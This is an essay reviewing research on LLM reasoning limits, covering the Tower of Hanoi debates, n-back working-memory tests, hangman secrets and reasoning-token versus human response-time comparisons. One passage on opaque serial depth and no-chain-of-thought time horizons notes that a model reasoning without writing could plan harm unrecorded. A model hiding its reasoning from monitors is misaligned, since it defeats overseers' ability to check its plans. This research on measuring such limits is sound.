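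On the easiest puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium size. Beyond a certain size, about eight discs for the Tower of Hanoi, both kinds failed almost every time. Two other findings seemed more damaging. As puzzles got harder, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of failure the chains got shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models failed at about the same number of discs as before.

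Shojaee and colleagues expected following a method to take much less computation than discovering one. They concluded that reasoning models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities and were poor at carrying out exact steps. They later published the work at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

### Whether the test was fair

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the results mostly reflected the experiment's design. His strongest criticism is that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-seat boat, so the models received zero for failing to solve an impossible problem.

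Lawsen also calculated how much text the Tower of Hanoi requires. At about ten tokens per move, 12 discs take some 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, which is over the limit. He asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, rather than list all 32,767 moves themselves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to give a precise success rate.

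In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river crossings and the towers of more than 12 discs, and pointed out that the models had already failed at much smaller sizes. The list of moves for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255. Lawsen accepts that the failures come well before the output limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. That may be right for longer puzzles, but it doesn't explain an illegal move this early in the eight-disc puzzle.

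In *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Goedecke (2025) offers some evidence that models give up early. When he gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disc puzzle, it soon wrote in its chain of thought that listing all the moves by hand was impossible, and it began looking for a shortcut. He argues that with more than eight or nine discs, the experiment no longer measures whether a model can work through the sequence, because the model is trying to avoid doing so. This would explain why the chains of thought get shorter. He examined only one model this way, and he acknowledges that the other puzzles, where models failed even though the solutions were much shorter, are a good objection to his view.

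The program-writing test is also weaker than it looks, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the internet and a model could reproduce one from its training data without being able to work it out. Shojaee and colleagues make this point to defend their decision not to allow tools, but it also weakens the test in which they gave models the algorithm. If the models had already learned it, as Goedecke argues, supplying it would hardly help.

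To answer objections like Goedecke's, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with the checkers puzzle, whose solution is less familiar, and again found no real improvement. However, the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. Following it by hand still requires the whole search, so the test doesn't show that models fail even when they only have to follow instructions. The algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi involves no search, but the solver must repeatedly stop to solve a smaller tower and remember where to resume, much like a reader of nested clauses.

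### A replication that supports both sides

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, it asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. If the length of the answer had been the main problem, this should have solved it. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more discs, so output limits can't be the whole explanation.

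They also had two copies of the model take turns. The pair did worse and struggled with as few as four discs. In most attempts the copies made no illegal moves, but they moved discs back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

The results for the river crossing were very different once every case had a solution. The model reliably moved 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat, but did worst with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but the solver only has to track how many pairs are left. With five pairs and three seats, very few sequences work, and the solver has to find one.

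The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Lawsen makes the same point about Blocks World, where the prompt asked for the shortest solution. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, although the checking program would have accepted any valid one.

### The arithmetic of small errors

Suppose a solver gets each move right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and it never corrects them. It then completes L moves without error with probability p^L. The table shows how often it would solve the Tower of Hanoi.

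| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

A solver that makes each move with 99.9% accuracy looks competent at seven discs and hopeless at twelve, although it is equally good at each move in both. Its success rate drops suddenly because each added disc doubles the length of the puzzle.

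*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proposed that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually as problems get harder, while reliance on superficial patterns should lead to an abrupt collapse. The table shows that a solver with a sound method and a small error rate would also collapse abruptly. Utsho and colleagues could have noticed this, since they give the same formula. They also define the point of collapse as where accuracy falls fastest, but every declining curve has such a point.

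*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the role of length more directly. The researchers kept the number of discs at ten, asked for only the first c moves, and labelled the discs in a random order so that a memorised solution would not help. As c increased, accuracy fell in the same way, and their model of accumulating errors fitted the results. They interpret the failures as many small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning. Because the number of discs never changed, this is better evidence than the original experiment that length alone can cause a collapse.

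Accumulating errors also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since a solver that knows the method can still make mistakes while using it. They explain some of the results that Shojaee and colleagues took as signs of inconsistent reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with 10. If mistakes are random and the first one comes at move 100 on average, about 39% of attempts will fail by move 50, so this difference could easily arise by chance.

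DeepSeek-R1's decline from eight discs to nine fits the formula well. The model solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, which implies an error on about 0.7% of moves. At that rate it would solve 3% of the nine-disc puzzles, and it would quite often solve none in 25 attempts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results don't fit a constant error rate per move. Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that it solved just under 80% of the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles and almost none with eight discs. Success on 80% of 127-move puzzles implies an error on about 0.18% of moves, and at that rate it should have solved about 64% of the eight-disc puzzles. A first mistake around move 40 or 50 implies an error rate of about 2%, some ten times higher. Something other than the length must have changed between seven discs and eight. The model may have checked its moves in its chain of thought only when the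 puzzle was short enough. This would also fit the shorter chains of thought, which random slips do not explain.

The formula also doesn't explain the failures on the river crossing, where models went wrong by the fourth of 11 moves. A solver with 99.9% accuracy per move would complete all 11 moves 99% of the time. The models had trouble finding the right moves in the first place.

Shojaee and colleagues argue that random errors are not the main cause of the collapse, because DeepSeek-R1 still failed when they removed the random draw from its choice of tokens. It did slightly worse, failing at eight discs instead of nine. This shows that the random draw didn't cause the collapse, but a model that always writes its most probable token will still make a mistake whenever that token is wrong, and these mistakes accumulate in the same way. Lawsen raises a better objection, that the formula assumes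 the solver can't notice and correct its errors.

Some models fail to notice their own mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, at the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi. At move 23 it put disc 5 on a peg that held the smaller disc 3, a mistake that a person with real discs would have seen at once. It continued for 40 more moves and then declared the puzzle solved, after about half of the 127 moves required.

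### Giving the model a board

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had models attempt the puzzle one move at a time. A program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position, so the model could see where the discs were, much as a person with real discs can. This should help a solver that fails only because it loses track. An error also no longer ruins the attempt, because the puzzle can be solved from any legal position.

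Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 did worse with the program than without it. They got stuck in loops. With eight discs, when they returned to a position, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time, even though they could see their whole history. This is evidence against the idea that these models failed only because they lost track of the discs, and it suggests that they often could not work out a good move from an unfamiliar position. But Su and colleagues ran each test only once and used the program only with models that were not in a reasoning mode. Their conclusion that apparent reasoning largely consists of following high-probability patterns goes well beyond this evidence.

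Models can also learn to use an external memory. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), researchers trained networks to read and write one, then tested them on longer problems than they had trained on. The models solved problems that involved evaluating a network of 1,000 logical steps. They generalized much less well to taller towers in the Tower of Hanoi, but this was a harder test because each added disc doubles the length of the answer.

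Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reduced the load much further. In November 2025 they reported that language models had solved a 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Their program gave the model the rule, the current position and the previous move, and asked for only the next move, much as Turing's worker does one step and leaves a note. It kept collecting answers to each request until one led by a set number of votes. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three answers will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

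Meyerson's result shows that language models can carry out individual steps of the method extremely reliably. But the researchers supplied the rule and the organisation, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would have come up with either. Su's models may have done so much worse because they had to plan for themselves, even though they had the position.

Newer models have also done better without such help, though unevenly. Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro failed there, but it passed every level up to the sixth on problems about whether logical conditions are consistent. Utsho and colleagues see this unevenness as a sign of brittle, puzzle-specific strategies. The unevenness does make it unlikely that a single limit on the number of reasoning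 steps explains the failures. But a person can also be good at logic and bad at spatial puzzles, and we would not usually say that person can't reason.

### The argument from human failure

Many people would probably fail to write out 255 moves correctly. Goedecke argues that people who can't do a thousand steps by hand usually lack patience, and that nobody concludes they are unable to reason. In his view, reasoning correctly for ten steps is still reasoning, even if the eleventh goes wrong.

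Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepts that many people make mistakes with eight discs, though he cites no study. He replies that people often fail because they lack memory, but that this doesn't excuse the mistakes of language models, which have "gigabytes of memory".

His reply treats two kinds of memory as the same. The position of eight discs on three pegs is one of 3^8, or 6,561, possibilities, which takes less than 13 bits to record. Both people and models have room to store that. The hard part is updating the position correctly 255 times and using it to choose each move. Sathe and colleagues' transformer had trouble tracking many symbols even without a storage limit, so gigabytes of memory don't guarantee good tracking. Direct tests of models' working memory give a better indication.

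Still, Marcus is right to ask for more than an analogy. The fact that people fail at this task shows that a competent reasoner can fail at it, but not that a model that fails is competent. Anyone who says a model was overloaded has to identify what overloaded it. Su's experiment removed the most obvious possible cause, and the models did no better.

Marcus also has an argument that doesn't depend on why people fail. He wants artificial general intelligence to combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers, and he sees little value in a system that makes arithmetic mistakes just because people do. That is a reasonable standard for a useful machine, even though people don't meet it. A model might meet it for this puzzle by writing and running a correct program. But a machine can fail to meet it and still reason, as people do.

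Iman Mirzadeh, one of the leaders of the Apple study, told Marcus that its argument was based on how the models went about the task, which he considered neither logical nor intelligent. He said it had never been that machines are unintelligent because they have limits and people don't. On easy puzzles, the models often found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On the hardest, they often fixed on an early wrong answer. They also did no better when given the algorithm.

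This is a better argument than one based on the failures alone, but people behave in similar ways. In Murawski and Bossaerts's knapsack experiment, many of those who found the best selection didn't seem to realise it, and people kept working long after it was worthwhile. The comparison is imperfect, because it is much easier to check a solution to the Tower of Hanoi than to check that a knapsack selection is the best one. Marcus himself also cites work by Subbarao Kambhampati showing that what models write in a chain of thought doesn't always correspond to what they do. If so, the tidiness of a chain of thought is weak evidence of how good the underlying process is.

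### Bias in the comparison

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks critics of neural networks often compare real machines with idealised people. He calls this "anthropofabulation", which means defining a mental ability by human performance while exaggerating how good that performance is. Critics say, for example, that networks are brittle or exploit shortcuts in a task, and Buckner replies that people do similar things, which the comparison usually leaves out. By the same reasoning, "a bright seven-year-old can do it" is a poor standard for eight discs unless someone has tested seven-year-olds with that many.

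Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two other mistakes. One is to overlook an obstacle that keeps a model from showing an ability but isn't part of that ability. For instance, a model can look worse at grammar when it is asked whether a sentence is grammatical than when we compare the probabilities it gives to a correct and an incorrect sentence. The impossible river crossings and the missing examples in the nested-sentence test were obstacles of this kind. The other mistake is to assume that a model lacks an ability because its method differs from the one people use. If a model solves a puzzle by a strategy no person would use, we should judge the strategy by how well it works on new cases.

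Millière and Rathkopf's warnings don't show that any particular model is competent, and bias can also favour machines. People tend to assume that a system that writes fluently understands what it writes, so they may excuse its failures too readily. Millière and Rathkopf accept this and recommend combining careful behavioural tests with studies of what happens inside a model.

### How to tell overload from missing competence

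A solver that fails because it is overloaded should improve when the load is reduced, while one that lacks a sound method should keep failing. Researchers can give the same tests to people and to models.

| Test | If the solver was overloaded | If it lacked a sound method |
|---|---|---|
| Give it a position and ask for one move | It is nearly always right | It is often wrong |
| Show the current position after every move | It solves taller towers | It improves little, or goes round in loops |
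| Change a rule, but keep the puzzle small | It adapts | It fails, or follows the old rule |
| Repeat the same puzzle many times | First mistakes occur in different places | The same mistake recurs |
| Show it a list of moves with one illegal move | It finds the mistake | It overlooks the mistake |

Changing a rule helps to rule out memorised solutions. For example, if discs in the Tower of Hanoi may move only between neighbouring pegs, moving n discs from one end peg to the other takes at least 3^n − 1 moves, which is 8 for two discs and 26 for three. A solver who understands the original puzzle should be able to work out the two-disc version, which is too short to overload anyone.

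The results so far are mixed. Meyerson's models were extremely reliable when they were given a rule and had to make only one move, as we would expect if overload was the problem. Su's models repeated themselves even when they were shown the position, which suggests that they lacked a method for choosing moves. The two teams used different models and gave them different amounts of help, so a better experiment would show the same model the position both with and without the rule.

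The Tower of Hanoi experiments described here tested only models. For a proper comparison, people would have to write out the 255 moves without seeing or drawing the discs, and fail if they made a single illegal move. They could then try again with real discs. If someone went wrong at move 45 of the written list but finished the real puzzle, we would conclude that they knew the method but had lost track. We should conclude the same about a model with the same results.

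## Whether language models have limits like ours

Overload can explain a language model's failure on a long problem only if the model has some limit on how much it can handle. Since 2023, researchers have given models versions of the tests psychologists have long used to measure such limits in people. Models make some of the same mistakes as people on these tests, and they tend to write more about problems that take people longer. But models store and use information so differently from people that the same mistake can have a different cause.

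### Whether a context window is a working memory

A model's context window loses information differently from human working memory. A person who can't rehearse three consonants forgets them within about 20 seconds, while text stays in the window, word for word, until the window is full or the software removes it.

The operation span task is a standard test of human working memory. People read a sum such as "(3 × 4) + 11 = 20", say whether it is right, read a word to remember, and go on to the next sum. The arithmetic leaves them little chance to rehearse the words. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) bases a test of language models on this task. A model taking the original version would still have every word in its input, like a person allowed to write the words down.

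The context window is therefore more like a notebook than a memory, and models can have trouble using a long one. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of a long input, and worst when it was in the middle. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text and asked questions that shared no important words with it. For example, the sentence might say that someone lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% correctly with short texts but only 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window. Developers have since replaced these models, but the results show that the size of a window is a poor measure of how much text a model can use.

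### The n-back task

In the n-back task, a person sees a series of letters, one at a time, and says for each whether it is the same as the letter n places earlier. If the letters are K, R, T, R, the second R is a match in the 2-back version but not in the 3-back version, because the letter three places earlier was K. The person has to remember the last n letters in order and update that list with each new letter. Most people do well at 1-back and much worse at 3-back.

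Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave this task to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They measured how well it told matches from non-matches using d′, a statistic that is 0 for guessing. A d′ of 1 corresponds, for example, to being right on 69% of matches and 69% of non-matches. They chose a d′ of 1 as the threshold for a model's capacity, and GPT-3.5 fell to about that at 3-back. They concluded that its capacity was strikingly similar to a person's and suggested that the mechanisms might be too. GPT-4 did far better, but they didn't test it beyond 3-back because of the cost.

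Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models had misunderstood the task. They asked each model to name the earlier letter as well as compare it with the current one, to see which letter the model had used. The table shows how often each model named the right letter.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
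| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen did the 1-back task almost throughout, whatever the instructions. If a person did this, we would say they had misunderstood the task, and would not infer anything about their memory. Gemma began the 2-back task correctly but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through the letters. When Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back answers into its earlier responses, it became more likely to give 1-back answers afterwards, so its own mistakes were leading to more mistakes.

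Llama did much better. After seeing worked examples of every version from 1-back upwards, it named the right letter 80% of the time at 8-back and 72% at 10-back, well beyond the level at which most people start to fail. This refutes the idea that language models in general have a capacity of about three. But Llama's accuracy declined as n increased, even though every letter was in its input. A person with the letters printed on a page could do 10-back almost perfectly by counting, so the decline needs another explanation.

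### Finding a letter and using it

Dongyu Gong, first author on the ChatGPT study, has since looked for that explanation inside the models. A transformer uses attention to draw on its input. For each token, it scores every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information stored for those tokens. Many components, called attention heads, do this in parallel. A model could therefore fail at n-back by attending to the wrong letter, or it could attend to the right letter and still have other letters interfere with its answer.

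People are especially likely to make mistakes on lures, letters that match an earlier one at nearly the right distance. In the 2-back task, where a letter counts as a match if it is the same as the one two places earlier, the last letter of R, T, K, R is a lure because the first R is three places earlier. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) found the same weakness in 15 models. At 2-back, the typical model wrongly reported a match for 79% of lures that were one place off, but for only 4% of other non-matching letters.

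Gong then examined the heads that contributed most to the task. When a model missed a true match, these heads had attended to the wrong place only 16% of the time at 2-back and 7% at 3-back. For lures, attention usually went to the lure, because the heads attend to the current letter wherever it appeared earlier. Yet the model had also computed how far back the letter was, and didn't use that information. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity correctly identified 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches at 2-back.

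To test what caused the errors, Gong changed the models while they were running. Sharpening the attention of the main heads raised d′ by only about 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of every letter except the target raised it by about 0.6, and helped in 42 of 43 cases. With this change, the largest model did better at 3-back than it normally did at 2-back. The change requires knowing which letter is the target, so it isn't a practical improvement, but it is strong evidence that interference between letters causes many of the errors.

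Several theories of human working memory also attribute its limits to interference, which would fit Oberauer's evidence that people remember the words on a list but confuse their positions. Frankland and colleagues explain the human limit by arguing that codes that are useful for generalising overlap with one another and get confused. Their explanation could also apply to a language model. These ideas are harder to test in people, because researchers can't erase half of a letter from a person's memory and see whether the person improves.

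But Gong also trained very small transformers on n-back alone, and those with two layers and a suitable way of recording position showed no decline from 1-back to 6-back. So models acquire interference when they learn from ordinary text, and the design of a transformer doesn't make it inevitable. The 15 models were also fairly small and had to answer without written reasoning, so larger models that write out the last few letters may avoid the problem altogether.

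### Crowded pictures

People confuse objects in pictures too. In 1982 Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt showed people coloured letters for a fraction of a second, and the viewers sometimes reported a letter in the colour of its neighbour. They had seen the right colours and letters but lost track of which colour belonged to which letter.

Declan Campbell and colleagues reported in 2024 that vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, make errors of this kind. The models easily found an object whose colour differed from the rest, however many objects there were. When looking for a particular combination of colour and shape, they did worse as the picture became more crowded. They also counted small numbers of objects well but larger numbers badly. The team, which included Griffiths and the *No Coincidence, George* researchers, again attributed the errors to shared codes, which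 give a model more bindings to get wrong as the number of objects grows.

People have the same difficulty mainly when they see a picture only briefly. With more time, they look at one object after another, which solves the problem for most pictures. Campbell and colleagues compared the models with the brain's rapid first response to a scene, before a person has time to do this. Some later models can do something similar by cropping and enlarging parts of a picture while they reason. If crowding stops causing errors when a model examines objects separately, as it largely does in people, that would support the binding explanation better than the errors alone do.

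### Keeping something in mind without writing it down

In n-back and in crowded pictures, everything the model needs is in its input. A person can also think of a number and keep it secret. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do this. The researchers asked 17 models to think of a whole number from one to ten without saying it. Then, in separate conversations, they asked whether the number was one, two, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. Anyone who picks a number and answers honestly will say yes to exactly one of the ten, so the ten proportions of yes answers should add up to 1.

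Seven of the models always said no, so their totals were 0. With a range of 1 to 10, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, at 1.085. More than half of this came from saying yes to 7, which is also the number people most often choose. But its total was 2.18 for a range of 1 to 3 and 0.08 for a range of 1 to 20, so the result for 1 to 10 seems to have been a coincidence.

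These failures occur because a chat model that says it has thought of a number, but doesn't write it down, has nowhere else to keep it until the next question. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit formally. Suppose a model has chosen a three-letter word, and the other player knows only that the middle letter is A. The word could be CAT or HAM. If the player guesses T, the right reply depends on the word, but the text of the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model will give each possible reply with the same probability and can't be reliably right in both.

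The proof doesn't apply to a model that always chooses the same word after the same opening, because it could work the word out again at every turn and never contradict itself. The theorem rules out only a secret that the conversation doesn't already determine, such as one picked at random. It still applies to hangman as people ordinarily play it. Reasoning models can choose a word in their hidden chain of thought, but standard chat software deletes this between turns. Baldelli and colleagues document the failure in late-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

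They also tested whether such secrets stayed consistent by copying a conversation partway through and asking each copy about a different word that would fit. Ordinary chat models of every size failed this test. Agents with a private notepad, which the software kept between turns, could keep to one secret. This limit therefore depends on whether developers give a model the kind of private memory that people have from birth.

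Huang and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that models lack the silent memory people use to plan and keep track of goals. Two further experiments support this less well than the first. In one, GPT-4o was supposed to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. When the researchers told it the object at every step, along with the correct ranking of all the objects, it still succeeded in only 27.5%, so most of its failures can't have come from forgetting a secret object. If every wrong answer led to a contradiction, an error on about one question in 200 would be enough to explain those failures.

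In the other experiment, a magic trick, the model had to think of four numbers, repeat them to make eight, move some around, set one aside and discard others until only one was left. If the steps are done correctly, the last number always matches the one set aside. Most models without a chain of thought almost never got the two to match. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time, o3-mini 97% of the time and o4-mini only 36%. The models that succeeded could write the numbers down in their chain of thought. Few people could rearrange eight numbers in their heads, and most would want to write them down too, so models and people look fairly similar in this case.

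### Thinking without writing

A fairer comparison with unaided human thought is what a model can do before it has written anything. The problem is in its input, but it can't write down intermediate results, so it has to find the answer within the fixed number of layers that produce the first token.

The effect shows up even in short questions. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model must first identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. Hu and Lewis cite a 2024 study by Eden Biran and colleagues, who found that early layers often completed the first step but later layers then failed to complete the second. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* discusses how researchers at Google DeepMind propose to measure this limit. The researchers find the longest chain of dependent calculations that a system can make without passing through something people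 can read, such as a written token. Writing a token ends one chain and lets another begin.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated what models can do within this limit. He gave models easy mathematics problems and made them answer immediately, then used METR's method to find how long people take on problems that a model solves half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about three and a half minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every nine months. Greenblatt measured this because a model that can reason without writing could plan something harmful without leaving a record of it.

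The human times are the weakest part of this estimate. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to guess how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. He thought the guesses were reasonable but would have preferred to time real people. Participants may also use scratch paper, so the figure probably compares a model that can't write out its working with people who can. People without paper would do worse.

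People and language models have different limits. Someone multiplying four-digit numbers in their head can take as many steps as they like but loses digits along the way, whereas a model that must answer immediately still has all the digits but runs out of steps. Both do better when they can write, but paper gives the person only storage, while a chain of thought also gives the model more rounds of calculation. In some tasks the extra rounds seem to be enough by themselves. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) mentions evidence that meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can sometimes replace a chain of thought, though they would not help a person do long multiplication.

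### Reasoning tokens and response times

If models need more rounds of calculation for harder problems, the length of their chains of thought might match the time people take. Andrea de Varda and colleagues tested this in 2025 on DeepSeek-R1 with seven kinds of task. Two were arithmetic, one in figures and one in words. The others were working through syllogisms, checking whether statements were consistent, working out relations such as who is taller than whom, judging causes in short stories, and solving visual puzzles with coloured grids.

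*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 within a task between the number of reasoning tokens R1 used and people's response times. The number of tokens therefore accounted for about a third of the variation in how long people took over problems of the same kind. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97, but this rests on only seven averages, and some of it may come from the length of the problems. People need longer to read a story than a sum, and a model may write more about a longer text. De Varda and colleagues found similar results with five other reasoning models.

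Three groups published objections. Vankov and colleagues changed a setting meant to control how much effort GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, puts into reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks, and the model wrote at length even about 2 + 2. They concluded that the model might have learned habits of writing rather than how to allocate effort. Yueqing Hu argued that a written chain of thought may help the model continue without describing the calculation that produces the answer. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that systems can behave alike but work differently.

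De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation was worth explaining even if the mechanisms differed. They claimed only that both models and people do more processing on problems that require more, not that they carry out the same steps. They also pointed out that people's accounts of their thinking are often unreliable, and nobody concludes from this that response times are uninformative. This is a good answer to Hu, because the length of a text can reflect how much calculation took place even if the words misdescribe it, but it concedes most of Dujmović's point.

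Hu and Wang then varied the effort setting across three levels, using two GPT-OSS models and six of the tasks. The correlation with human times was almost the same at every level, and they concluded that models learn how to allocate effort during training. But the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, and Hu and Wang say in describing their method that a stable correlation would be uninformative in that case. They interpret the setting as an upper limit that the models rarely reached. This is possible, but the problems may also have been too easy to need more reasoning.

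Their arithmetic results are more useful. People take longer on problems that involve carrying when the problems are written in digits, but not reliably longer when they are written in words. The larger GPT-OSS model showed the same difference, which a general tendency to write more about longer problems is unlikely to produce. Yueqing Hu and other colleagues had also compared reasoning models with smaller models trained to imitate their chains of thought. The smaller models wrote in the same style, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the reasoning models. Training that rewarded right answers seems to have produced a closer match to people than copying the text did.

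### Where the match weakens

One remaining objection is that a model could learn to write more when it sees signs of difficulty in these tasks, such as the number of digits in a sum or the form of a syllogism. Arthur therefore used problems without such signs. People read the beginning and end of a very short story and chose the more plausible of two explanations for what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Either Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but nothing in the form of the sentences shows this.

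Arthur tested 120 people on 160 such problems, with each person doing a quarter of them. Problem length had a correlation of 0.67 with response time, so he removed its effect before comparing people with models. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model that Arthur asked to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20, which wasn't reliably lower than R1's 0.33. The match therefore extends to problems without obvious signs of difficulty, though it is usually weaker there. It also may not depend on the special training of reasoning models.

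People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on problems that R1 solved, and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning about the problems rather than remembering answers. However, people would have averaged 50% on the problems R1 got wrong by guessing at random. The official answers to some of these problems may be doubtful, in which case anyone sensible would often disagree with them, whatever their method.

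The match largely disappears in *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), which used data from Italians who had judged the meanings of invented words. In one experiment, people saw a real word and chose which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. People judge these meanings partly by how a word looks and sounds, much as English speakers might expect an invented word beginning with "gl" to refer to something shiny.

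Chen and colleagues compared people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens used by DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, in two experiments and with two versions of the instructions for each model. Only one of the eight correlations was statistically reliable, at 0.28. If there were no real relation and the eight tests were independent, at least one would appear reliable about a third of the time. But each experiment had only 50 problems, so a weak relation could easily have been missed.

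The models may have been guessing. When o4-mini answered the same problems three times, it gave the same answer every time on only 16% to 32% of them, depending on the experiment and instructions. Three coin tosses agree 25% of the time. If a model is guessing, there is no reason to expect it to write more about the problems people find harder. Chen and colleagues suggest that tokens are partly responsible. GPT-4o receives the invented word "mesetta" as the tokens "mes" and "etta", which preserves a real Italian ending, but it receives "silargloipe" as "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". An Italian reader can notice any group of letters, while a model receives only the groups its developers' software makes. Most of the models had also been trained mainly on English.

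### Similar symptoms and similar causes

The contrast between arithmetic and invented words suggests that the efforts of people and models match when a problem is solved in steps. Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two, for a person or for a model that works in stages. People likewise spent longer on knapsack problems and other puzzles that need more search. If both systems can solve a problem step by step, the problem itself can make their efforts rise together, so the match tells us little about whether they share a limit. Judgements about invented words don't have steps of this kind, and the efforts of people and models didn't match on them.

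The evidence from n-back is better because Gong intervened on the suspected cause and errors became less frequent. Interference between items is the limit that models most plausibly share with people, though the items may interfere for different reasons. People who have just read a list of letters tend to confuse those that sound alike, such as B and V, because they repeat the letters silently to remember them. If models confused different letters, perhaps those that often appear in similar contexts, their interference would resemble ours only in a general way.

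Some human limits don't apply to models. Text in a context window doesn't fade after 20 seconds, and Llama could do the 8-back task. Models also have limits that people don't, including a fixed number of steps before each token and, in ordinary chat software, nowhere to store information hidden from the user. So if a person and a model both fail a task without paper and succeed with it, they may have failed for different reasons. The shared result does mean that, for both, a test without paper measures something quite different from a test with it.

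## What "superhuman" means once resources are counted

Calling a machine superhuman at a task means comparing its performance with people's. Both depend on conditions, such as whether each side could write things down, and changing those conditions can change which side does better. The claim is therefore incomplete without details of who the people were, what time and aids they had, and what computation and tools the machine used.

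### An accountant and a program

Suppose a researcher gives the same bookkeeping problems to an accountant and a program. The accountant earns $40 an hour and spends three minutes on each problem. She gets 95% right with a notepad and 60% without one. The program gets 40% right if it has to answer at once. If it can write out its working, it gets 70% right in ten seconds for 10 cents, 85% for $2, and 90% for $4.

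| Conditions | Accountant | Program | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the program may write, and it spends $4 a problem | 60% | 90% | Program |
| Both may write, with no limit on time or cost | 95% | 90% | Accountant |
| Neither may write | 60% | 40% | Accountant |
| Both may write, for ten seconds | 10% | 70% | Program |
| Both may write, at $2 a problem | 95% | 85% | Accountant |
| Both may write, at 10 cents a problem | 10% | 70% | Program |

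Based on the first row, a company selling the program could truthfully say that it beat a professional accountant by 30 points. But the accountant wins when both have somewhere to write and when neither does. At equal cost, the winner depends on the budget, because $2 buys three minutes of her time and 10 cents buys nine seconds.

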